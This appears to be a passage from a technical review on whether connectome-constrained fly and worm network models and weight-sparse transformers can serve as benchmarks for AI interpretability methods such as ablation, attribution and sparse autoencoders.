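A null model is a comparison network that keeps some properties of the real wiring and randomises the rest. Suppose four neurons form two pairs, and the members of each pair excite each other:

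A → B, B → A, C → D, D → C

A naive random network keeps only the number of neurons and connections. It might have the connections A → B, A → C, A → D and B → C. Neuron A now has three outputs and no inputs, while D has one input and no outputs. If this network behaves differently from the original, the cause may simply be that some neurons have more inputs or outputs than before.

Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this problem. It picks two connections and exchanges their targets, so A → B and C → D become A → D and C → B. The four connections are then:

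A → D, D → C, C → B, B → A

Every neuron still has one input and one output, but the two pairs have become a single ring. A signal from A used to return after two steps without reaching C or D. It now passes through all four neurons and returns after four steps. If the original network does better than this one, the number of connections per neuron can't explain the difference, but the mutual connections, the length of the loops, or something else that the exchange destroyed still could.

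### An advantage that disappeared

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used both kinds of null model on flyvis. The networks had to report the direction of moving edges, and Dhiman compared them after 5 and 10 training steps. The loss is the squared error in the reported direction, and activity is the average size of the neurons' responses. The table shows how much higher each was in the random network after 5 steps:

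| Starting values | Random network | Extra loss | Extra activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a model trained with the real wiring | Naive | 0.1841 | 1.2056 |
| Fresh, the same for both networks | Naive | −0.0020 | 0.0323 |
| Fresh, the same for both networks | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 | −0.0106 |

The real wiring's apparent advantages in the first comparison, faster learning and much lower activity, came mostly from the parameters both networks started with, which an earlier training run had adjusted to the real wiring. When both networks started afresh, the advantage in loss disappeared, along with about 97% of the difference in activity. Degree-preserving rewiring removed the remaining difference in activity. Repeating this last comparison with five rewired networks gave much the same result.

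Dhiman's experiment is good evidence that the original advantage came from an unfair comparison, but much weaker evidence that the real wiring has no advantage. It compared the networks after only 5 or 10 training steps, whereas the released flyvis models trained for 250,000. In the repeated comparison, the average loss was 0.5155 with the real wiring and 0.5172 with the rewired networks. If the loss averages the errors in the two coordinates of direction, as most software does by default, a decoder that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5. In that case, neither kind of network had learned anything useful, and a difference in what they could eventually learn would not yet show.

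The rewiring was also incomplete. Dhiman made 250,000 exchanges in each rewired network, which could change at most 500,000 of its 1.5 million connections. At least two thirds of the fly's wiring therefore remained in the "random" networks. Dhiman acknowledges the short training and the incomplete rewiring, and limits the conclusion to early learning.

### Recognising shapes and numbers

Two studies from October 2026 trained whole-brain networks for longer and reached more favourable conclusions about the fly's wiring. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) connected the female fly connectome to a model of the fly's eye. Activity spread through the brain in three steps, and a simple classifier took the average activity of the Kenyon cells in the mushroom body as input.

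The network had to distinguish blue from yellow, circles from stars, and larger from smaller numbers of dots. It was right about 64% of the time on shapes. It was right on dots 64% of the time when one colour had 1.5 times as many as the other, and 85% of the time when one colour had five times as many. The two colours covered the same total area, so the network could not judge number by area.

The network relied on more than "structure alone", because training adjusted a separate strength for every connection, up to a limit set by its synapse count, and could also make it excitatory or inhibitory. Only the colour task needed little training, since the network reached 92% with the measured synapse counts. But every scrambled network also learned to distinguish colours almost perfectly, so performance on that task is not evidence that the fly's particular wiring matters.

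The other two tasks separated the networks:

| Scrambled network | What it keeps | Total wiring length | Accuracy compared with the real wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Each neuron's number of outgoing connections | Much longer | Higher |
| Connection-pruned | The total wiring length, after removing connections from an unconstrained network | Same | Higher |
| Synapse-bin | How many synapses span each distance | Same | Lower |
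| Neuron-bin | Which neurons connect, but not how many synapses they share | Same | Lower |

Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for its length, because it outperforms the two networks that resemble it most. But the connection-pruned network has the same total wiring length and performs better. The fly's advantage therefore holds only against networks that also keep its mixture of short and long connections.

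The three-step limit may explain part of this. In the unconstrained network, long connections carry activity to nearly every neuron by the second step, so the network can use more of the brain before the classifier reads the answer. The study also used only one scrambled network of each kind, and another made by the same rules might have scored quite differently.

### Teaching the connectome to add

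*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) used a larger number of scrambled networks and scrambled them more thoroughly. Its artificial network, built from the male fly connectome, has one unit per neuron and about 25.6 million connections. The connectome determined only which units connect. Training set the strength and sign of each connection separately, while the parts that fed in the problem and read out the answer stayed fixed. This rules out the explanation for the sphinx, that a trained decoder produces the behaviour.

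The network learned to add whole numbers that total up to 100. Cho and colleagues trained it on 3,584 sums and tested it on 792 others. They kept pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same set, so no test sum was a training sum in reverse order.

| Wiring | Accuracy in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 97%, 96%, 99%, 79% | 92.8% |
| Three degree-preserving rewirings | Eight runs, from 64% to 72% | 67.9% |

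Even the worst run with the real wiring beat the best run with scrambled wiring. Always giving the same answer would have scored 0.5%.

In a second task, the network received sequences of signals through the connectome's leg neurons, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another, and had to match each sequence to its description. The real wiring scored 71%, while 20 rewired networks scored between 37% and 59%. Chance was about 17%. If the real wiring were no different from the rewired networks, it would score highest about 1 time in 21. Its lead over them averaged 26 percentage points with the arrangement of inputs and outputs that Cho and colleagues had used to develop their method, and 12 to 16 points with three other arrangements.

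They also ran the control that the Beat Saber fly needed. On a subset of the test, the network's score fell from 61% to 19% when they gave it the leg signals from a different example, so the network was using its input.

These results don't contradict Dhiman's. Cho and colleagues trained their networks to a useful level of performance. They made five exchanges per connection, which left less than 1% of the original connections, while Dhiman made about one exchange for every six connections. Each connection in Cho and colleagues' networks also had its own strength, whereas in flyvis all connections in a class share one strength factor.

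Something about the fly's wiring beyond the number of connections per neuron therefore helped on both tasks, though it may not be specific to flies. In the real connectome, about 30% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after rewiring, which is the same loss of mutual connections as in the four-neuron example. Rewiring also shortened the average route between the leg neurons and the outputs from 2.6 steps to 1.4. Cho and colleagues suggest testing null models that preserve such features. If a random network with many mutual connections could add just as well, an engineer could get the benefit without a connectome.

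*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* also reports an advantage for the real wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with the fly's wiring to move a simulated fly body, and it learned faster and made smaller errors than the alternatives. According to Cho and colleagues, the alternatives included a degree-preserving rewiring. The sphinx shows that a fly body can walk without fly wiring, but the fly's wiring may still make the task easier to learn.

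None of this shows how a network does its task. Cho and colleagues' network was about equally accurate on sums with and without carrying. It might carry digits or have learned the answers in some other way, and its accuracy doesn't show which. Flies don't do arithmetic, so nobody can check either explanation against the animal.

### Ordinary networks on the fly's task

Comparing flyvis with an ordinary artificial network is a different kind of control. Dhawan trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, to estimate motion from the film clips used for flyvis. There were five networks of each size, and the sizes ranged from 8,161 parameters, the same number as flyvis with its decoder, to nearly a million.

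The convolutional networks estimated motion slightly better than flyvis. Always estimating zero motion would give an error of 1,210 on the test clips. The average error was 1,133 for ten versions of flyvis, 1,099 for the small convolutional networks and 1,029 for the large ones. Some of these clips may have been in flyvis's training data, which would have lowered its error.

Dhawan then tested both kinds of network on reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern swaps light and dark at every step and seems to move backwards. Flies respond to the illusion too, and Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector predicts it. If brighter than average counts as +1 and darker as −1, then when a bright bar at point A turns dark as it reaches point B, the detector's output is 1 × −1 = −1, which signals motion from B to A.

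With the wider of the two patterns Dhawan used, the number of networks that reversed direction depended on its speed:

| Speed (degrees per second) | 197 | 99 | 66 | 39 | 20 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flyvis, out of 50 | 3 | 32 | 37 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolutional networks, out of 15 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Both kinds of network reverse mainly at 66 and 99 degrees per second, so the illusion doesn't require the fly's wiring. It is also poor evidence that a network uses the fly's mechanism. Swapping light and dark in a regular pattern of bars has the same effect as shifting the pattern by half its period, so apart from some flicker, the stimulus contains a pattern that actually moves backwards. A network could respond to that motion without combining bright and dark signals as a fly does. The results at the slowest speed mean little, because only 13 of the 50 flyvis models passed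 the matching test with ordinary motion.

Like flyvis, the convolutional networks also fail to respond to stationary brightness ramps as real flies do. In flies, this response depends largely on T4 and T5. No convolutional network met Dhawan's criterion for either ramp orientation, and only three flyvis models met it for each. The typical flyvis response to the ramps was less than 3% of its response to a moving pattern.

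Dhawan also looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network report the opposite direction. Such adversarial changes are chosen to mislead a particular network, and random noise of the same size never had this effect in 660 trials. The table gives the typical size of the smallest successful change as a fraction of the pattern's contrast:

| Network | Parameters | Contrast 0.5 | Contrast 0.25 |
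|---|---|---|---|
| flyvis | 8,161 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Small convolutional | 8,161 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Medium convolutional | 50,002 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Large convolutional | 988,418 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Flyvis is about twice as robust as the small network, but the larger networks close most of that gap, so the gap is weak evidence that the fly's wiring makes flyvis robust. Some difference remains at full contrast, where changes within the permitted size misled three of six convolutional networks but none of the ten flyvis models.

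Dhawan does not attribute these differences to the wiring, because the networks differ in too many other ways. Signals in flyvis travel around loops and each cell type has its own time constant, while the convolutional networks have no loops and receive only the last 300 milliseconds of input. They were also trained for 30,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for flyvis. To isolate the effect of the wiring, a researcher would have to train scrambled versions of flyvis for the same 250,000 steps.

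### What to score, and when to retrain

Networks that work differently from the fly can also produce walking, game scores and responses to illusions, so a benchmark for interpretability methods has to score claims about what happens inside the network. For flyvis, comparisons with single-cell recordings already provide some evidence beyond behaviour. For the sphinx, a benchmark could test whether silencing the worm neurons named in an explanation has the predicted effect on the legs.

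The effect of such a change depends on whether the decoder is then retrained. In the two-neuron example, a decoder trained on network X adds the two signals. If a researcher replaces network X with network Y without retraining the decoder, the leg receives 1, 3, −1, −3 and moves wrongly. If the researcher also retrains the decoder, the movement is correct again. The first result shows that this trained model depends on network X, and the second shows that the behaviour doesn't require it. Dhiman mixed up these two issues in the first comparison by using parameters that suited the real network in a scrambled one.

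A benchmark should score an explanation of a model without changing the model. Attributing a result to the fly's wiring requires also training networks with scrambled wiring, from the same kind of starting point and for as long, and showing that they score lower. This comparison needs several thoroughly rewired networks, some of which keep the mutual connections and the connection lengths.

The same scrambled networks can be used to test whether an AI agent relies on cell names. Dhiman's rewiring kept the cell-type labels, so a scrambled flyvis still has cells called Mi1 and T4. Intervening on the scrambled network could show that the textbook account of these cells no longer fits.

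## Whether results on fly and worm models carry over to AI networks

A method could explain every version of flyvis correctly and still fail on a language model, which has billions of weights and no named cell types. The fourth premise was that a method's success on fly and worm circuits is some evidence that it will work on AI networks. Whether this premise holds depends on how the networks differ and which methods those differences affect.

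### Comparing flyvis with a language model

In 2024 Mineault and colleagues listed the main differences between interpreting brains and interpreting artificial networks. Some of them disappear when the brain circuit is a simulation. Researchers can read every weight and signal in flyvis, edit it freely and run it without noise, just as they can with a language model. The differences in design and size remain:

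| | flyvis | Large language model | Methods most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 64 named cell types | Unlabelled neurons | Circuit discovery |
| Signal flow | Loops, in continuous time | Layers and attention | Attribution |
| Connections | About 1 in 1,400 of those possible, with fixed signs | Mostly non-zero weights of either sign | Reading mechanisms from weights |
| Sharing | One strength factor per connection class, in every column | Same weights at every position in the text | Ablation of single connections |
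| Fitted parameters | 734 | Billions | Any ranking of components |
| Origin | Evolved wiring, trained strengths | Trained weights | Studies of how mechanisms form |

A circuit search needs a list of candidate parts. In flyvis, the search can add or remove whole cell types, because biologists have already sorted the neurons into types. Neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to look for better units, a step that searches on flyvis skip.

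Loops make attribution less accurate. Suppose a cell receives an input of 1 and also excites itself through a connection of strength *w*. It settles at:

activity = 1 / (1 − *w*)

With *w* = 0.5, the activity is 2, and removing the connection lowers it by 1. The slope with respect to *w* is 1/(1 − *w*)² = 4, so attribution estimates a loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the true value. With *w* = 0.9, the estimate is 90 and the true loss is 9. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning uses its own output as input, but most interpretability methods analyse one pass at a time.

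Neuroscientists often study recurrent circuits as dynamical systems, for example by looking for states in which the activity settles. Mineault and colleagues note that transformers are poorly suited to this kind of analysis, so success with these tools on the fly's heading circuit would be little evidence that they work on language models. Methods for explaining attention can't be tested on flyvis, because it has no attention mechanism.

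Two unconnected flyvis cells can't affect each other directly. In a transformer, every component writes to and reads from a shared set of channels called the residual stream, so almost any two components have some direct link. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that these links can be misleading. The study calculated the roughly 331 million links among the tokens, features and outputs of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct link from the token "IN" to an output favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the least effective 70% of the links barely changed the model's performance. A method that looks for the strongest weights might therefore work on flyvis and fail on a transformer.

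Connections of the same class share weights in flyvis, so removing a class removes about 2,500 connections on average. This matters less than it seems to, because removing one weight from a language model also removes it at every position in the text. However, flyvis can't test whether a method can pick out one important connection among thousands of the same class.

The difference in size has a larger effect. In flyvis, the best attribution method ranked about 18 (3%) of the less important connection classes above a typical important one. A researcher could check that many, but 3% of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion activations on one long prompt would be about 81 million.

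Flyvis is closer in origin to an AI network than a real fly is, because gradient descent set its connection strengths. Biologists can learn about a circuit by comparing species, but Mineault and colleagues see no ready equivalent in AI. AI researchers can instead compare stages of training, but the flyvis release contains only the final parameters.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition deserves more attention than the other differences because many recent interpretability methods are designed to undo it. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks store features in superposition, as overlapping directions in their activity (recounted in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*). This saves space and does little harm if few features are present at once.

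Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative. It can give the features three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

feature 1 = (1, 0),  feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87),  feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their directions add up. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero:

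| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads single features perfectly. Two features together come out at half strength, and all three together cancel out.

A researcher can learn little about this network by ablating neurons. Without neuron 2, features 2 and 3 both produce an activity of −0.5 in neuron 1, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The researcher would correctly conclude that neuron 2 matters for both features, but could not remove feature 2 alone by ablating a neuron.

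A neuron that responds to several things isn't proof of superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that a single neuron can do this incidentally, whereas superposition is a property of a whole layer.

### What a sparse autoencoder can recover

A sparse autoencoder must recover the three directions from the activity of the two neurons alone. Two possible lists of directions, all of length 1, are the true directions and a set of four that each raise or lower a single neuron. Both lists can rebuild the activity exactly, so the penalty on the total size of the entries decides between them. With the true directions, each feature adds 1 to the penalty. With the other list, feature 1 still adds 1, but features 2 and 3 each add 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. Training therefore favors the true directions.

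The same penalty can make the autoencoder wrongly merge two features into one. If features 1 and 2 always occur together, the neurons' activity is (0.5, 0.87) whenever either is present. Representing this activity as two features gives a penalty of 2, but a single entry pointing in that direction gives a penalty of 1, so the autoencoder would use the single entry.

The researcher also has to choose how many directions an autoencoder learns without knowing how many features there are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats these directions as candidates that need further evidence. That evidence is hard to get in an ordinary language model, and common automated scores don't separate trained transformers from random ones.

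The idea behind these autoencoders came partly from neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to work in the 1990s that decomposed natural images into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. The fly model flyvis, however, has little need for superposition. Its decoder estimates two numbers at each of 721 points, or 1,442 in total, and the network has 45,669 neurons, about 32 for each number. If every feature has its own specialised cell, an autoencoder should return the cells. Testing the method on flyvis would then show whether it produces false features, but not whether it can separate overlapping ones.

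A failure would also be hard to interpret. The method assumes that only a few features are active at a time, but many cell types in a column probably respond to the same passing edge. It is also uncertain whether flyvis lacks superposition. For example, the two versions that still detect direction without T4 and T5 might spread information about direction across several cell types.

Literature searches up to early December 2026 found no test of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder on a connectome-constrained model. A transcoder is a network related to the sparse autoencoder that predicts a component's output from its input through a sparse layer. The searches also found no test on such a model of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, but the search terms did not include that method's name.

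The most closely related studies use similar methods and data in different combinations. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer trained on neural recordings, and *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) matched features from vision models to human brain scans. In *Connectome Constrained Unsupervised Learning Reveals Emergent Visual*, Toyoda, Kai and Watanabe (2025) modeled the fly's optic lobe as an autoencoder that reconstructs photoreceptor input, but they did not use an autoencoder to interpret a network.

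A researcher could add superposition to flyvis by mixing the signals of the 64 cell types in each column into 20 channels, then testing whether an autoencoder can recover the cell types. The correct answer would be known, but only because the researcher had created the superposition artificially.

### Smells in the mushroom body

Mineault and colleagues suggest that artificial networks represent information in a more tangled way than brains do, though they also say neurons with mixed responses are ubiquitous in the brain. In the fly, the mushroom body is the best place to look for such neurons. A smell activates several types of receptor, and each type responds to many smells. A few dozen types can therefore distinguish a much larger number of smells, which resembles superposition.

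The signals then spread to a much larger group of neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which combines several inputs. Suppose one smell activates receptors A and B, and another activates B and C. A Kenyon cell that fires only when A and B are both active responds only to the first smell, even though both smells activate B. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) cites imaging studies that found sparse activity in these cells.

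Kenyon cells therefore work somewhat like an autoencoder's wide layer. Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026) use the same design in *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*. About 5% of their 1,024 simulated Kenyon cells respond to any one image, and each cell receives a random selection of inputs.

If real Kenyon cells also receive largely random inputs, they would be a poor ground truth for testing interpretability methods. No cell would be wired to represent a particular smell, and the wiring of the mushroom body differs between flies. It would be better to train an autoencoder on simulated receptor signals and compare the features it learns with the smells, which the researcher controls. Flyvis doesn't include the mushroom body, so this test would need another model.

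### When a failure counts against a method

Small circuits might still be useful for exposing bad methods. If a method can't explain a few hundred connections whose effects are known, it seems unlikely to explain billions. Success on a small circuit is weak evidence that a method would work on a large network, because it might be due to the circuit's size.

Whether that is right depends on how often good and bad methods pass. Call a method good if it works on language models, and suppose that half of all methods are good. With made-up pass rates, the results would be:

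| Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Chance of being good after a pass | Chance of being good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

In the first row, a failure is strong evidence against a method and a pass is weak evidence for it, as argued. In the second row, good methods fail more often because the test network differs from a language model in irrelevant ways, so a failure is almost as uninformative as a pass.

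Some transformer methods would certainly fail on flyvis for reasons unrelated to how well they work on transformers. For instance, the logit lens applies a language model's final output weights to activity from earlier layers. This makes sense only because all the layers share the residual stream, and flyvis has no equivalent.

Ablation doesn't depend on a transformer's design, because it needs only a component to remove and a simulation to rerun. Attribution partly does. It can be run on any model that provides gradients, as flyvis does, but loops can make its estimates inaccurate, as in the cell that excites itself. Loops don't seem to have made the estimates much less accurate in flyvis, where the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was about 0.9 under zero ablation.

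Existing results support the claim that a method's success on a fly or worm model is weak evidence that it will work on AI networks. Ordinary attribution did well on flyvis, but for one type of component in GPT-2 Large its estimates were almost unrelated to the measured effects. The results also give reasons to doubt that a method that fails on a fly or worm model will fail on AI networks. Integrated gradients did worse than a single slope in flyvis but better in Zhang and Wang's language models, and Dhawan traced attribution's low scores largely to mismatched interventions.

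A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if the network meets the method's assumptions and the scoring tests for what the method is designed to find. Running the method on a second network can help show whether the first network's design caused the failure. Dhawan's convolutional networks, which have no loops, learned the same task as flyvis, so a method that works on them but fails on flyvis may be failing because of the loops.

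### Transformers trained to be simple

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test that almost perfectly meets the assumptions of a sparse autoencoder. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active send a signal at each position in the text, so the MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

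They gave a sparse autoencoder 8,192 entries and let it use eight at a time, so it could in principle have found exactly those vectors. For each true vector, they measured how closely the autoencoder's best-matching entry matched its direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for a transcoder. The transcoder also scored higher when they changed the number of active entries or used other kinds of sparsity.

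This failure should worry users of sparse autoencoders because it is hard to attribute to the network. That reasoning depends on the neurons being the right units. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 neurons and use each description to predict which new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% by chance.

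They also deliberately produced superposition by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the one with 8,192. About 150 of the larger MLP's neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller one responded to. A researcher could train an autoencoder on the smaller MLP and check how many of the larger MLP's neurons it recovers, a test that flyvis doesn't offer.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, which is close to the sparseness of flyvis. Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that restricting the weights removes interference weights like the one from "IN" to "utions".

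Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and pruned them to find circuits for 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. In a ten-token text, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold between these values can distinguish them. But two open brackets in a twenty-token text also give 0.1. From this, they predicted that the full model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

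Sparse weights did not remove superposition completely, and some concepts were still spread over several neurons. Individual weights are often hard to explain too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time and had a language model write a rule for when each one matters. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which should repair the damage, and only where it didn't, which should leave the damage in place. On new text, the rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

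The pruned circuits can also be wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, pruned a similar model on a nonsense task, in which "when" had to come after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. A circuit of about 30 components got more than 95% of cases right, although the model had never learned the task.

In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences that paired a male and a female name. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it must have used a different method. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He acknowledges that replacing removed signals with averages,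 as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits than replacing them with zero.

### Which test suits which method

On the four premises, the two kinds of network have different strengths:

| Premise | Fly and worm models | Sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know how the circuit works | In outline, for a few circuits | In detail, for a few simple tasks |
| They know it by means other than the method under test | Partly, from recordings and anatomy | Only where the design fixes the units |
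| A wrong explanation scores worse than a right one | For single effects, but not always for mechanisms | For single effects and known units, but not always for circuits |
| Success tells us something about AI networks | Weak evidence | Better evidence, from small models |

The ground truth for fly and worm models is more independent of the interpretability methods being tested. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by ablating components, so using those circuits to score another ablation method would be partly circular. Recordings from living animals avoid this problem wherever the model works as the animal does.

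Sparse transformers are more relevant to AI than connectome models are, because they process text or code with the same kinds of component as large language models. The bracket error is direct evidence that researchers can use a mechanism found in a sparse model to predict what an ordinary one will do. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable AI systems.

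| Method | Suitable test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation and attribution | flyvis | Researchers can measure every single effect |
| Circuit discovery | Planted circuits and the fly walking model | Anyone can run a proposed circuit to check it |
| Inferring connections from recordings | flyvis with hidden weights, and the worm atlas | The true weights or measured effects are available |
| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Transformers with few active neurons | The units are known |
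| Explaining attention | Planted circuits and weight-sparse transformers | Fly and worm models have no attention |
| Parameter decomposition | Planted circuits | In flyvis, cell types already divide up the weights |
| AI agents that write explanations | Reversed or scrambled versions of flyvis | Reciting the textbook gives the wrong answer |

Attribution can run on all of these networks, so researchers can test what reduces its accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues' two MLPs compute nearly the same function, but one uses specialised neurons and the other uses superposition. Comparing attribution's errors in the two would help estimate how much superposition affects its accuracy, an effect that comparing a fly model with a language model could not isolate.
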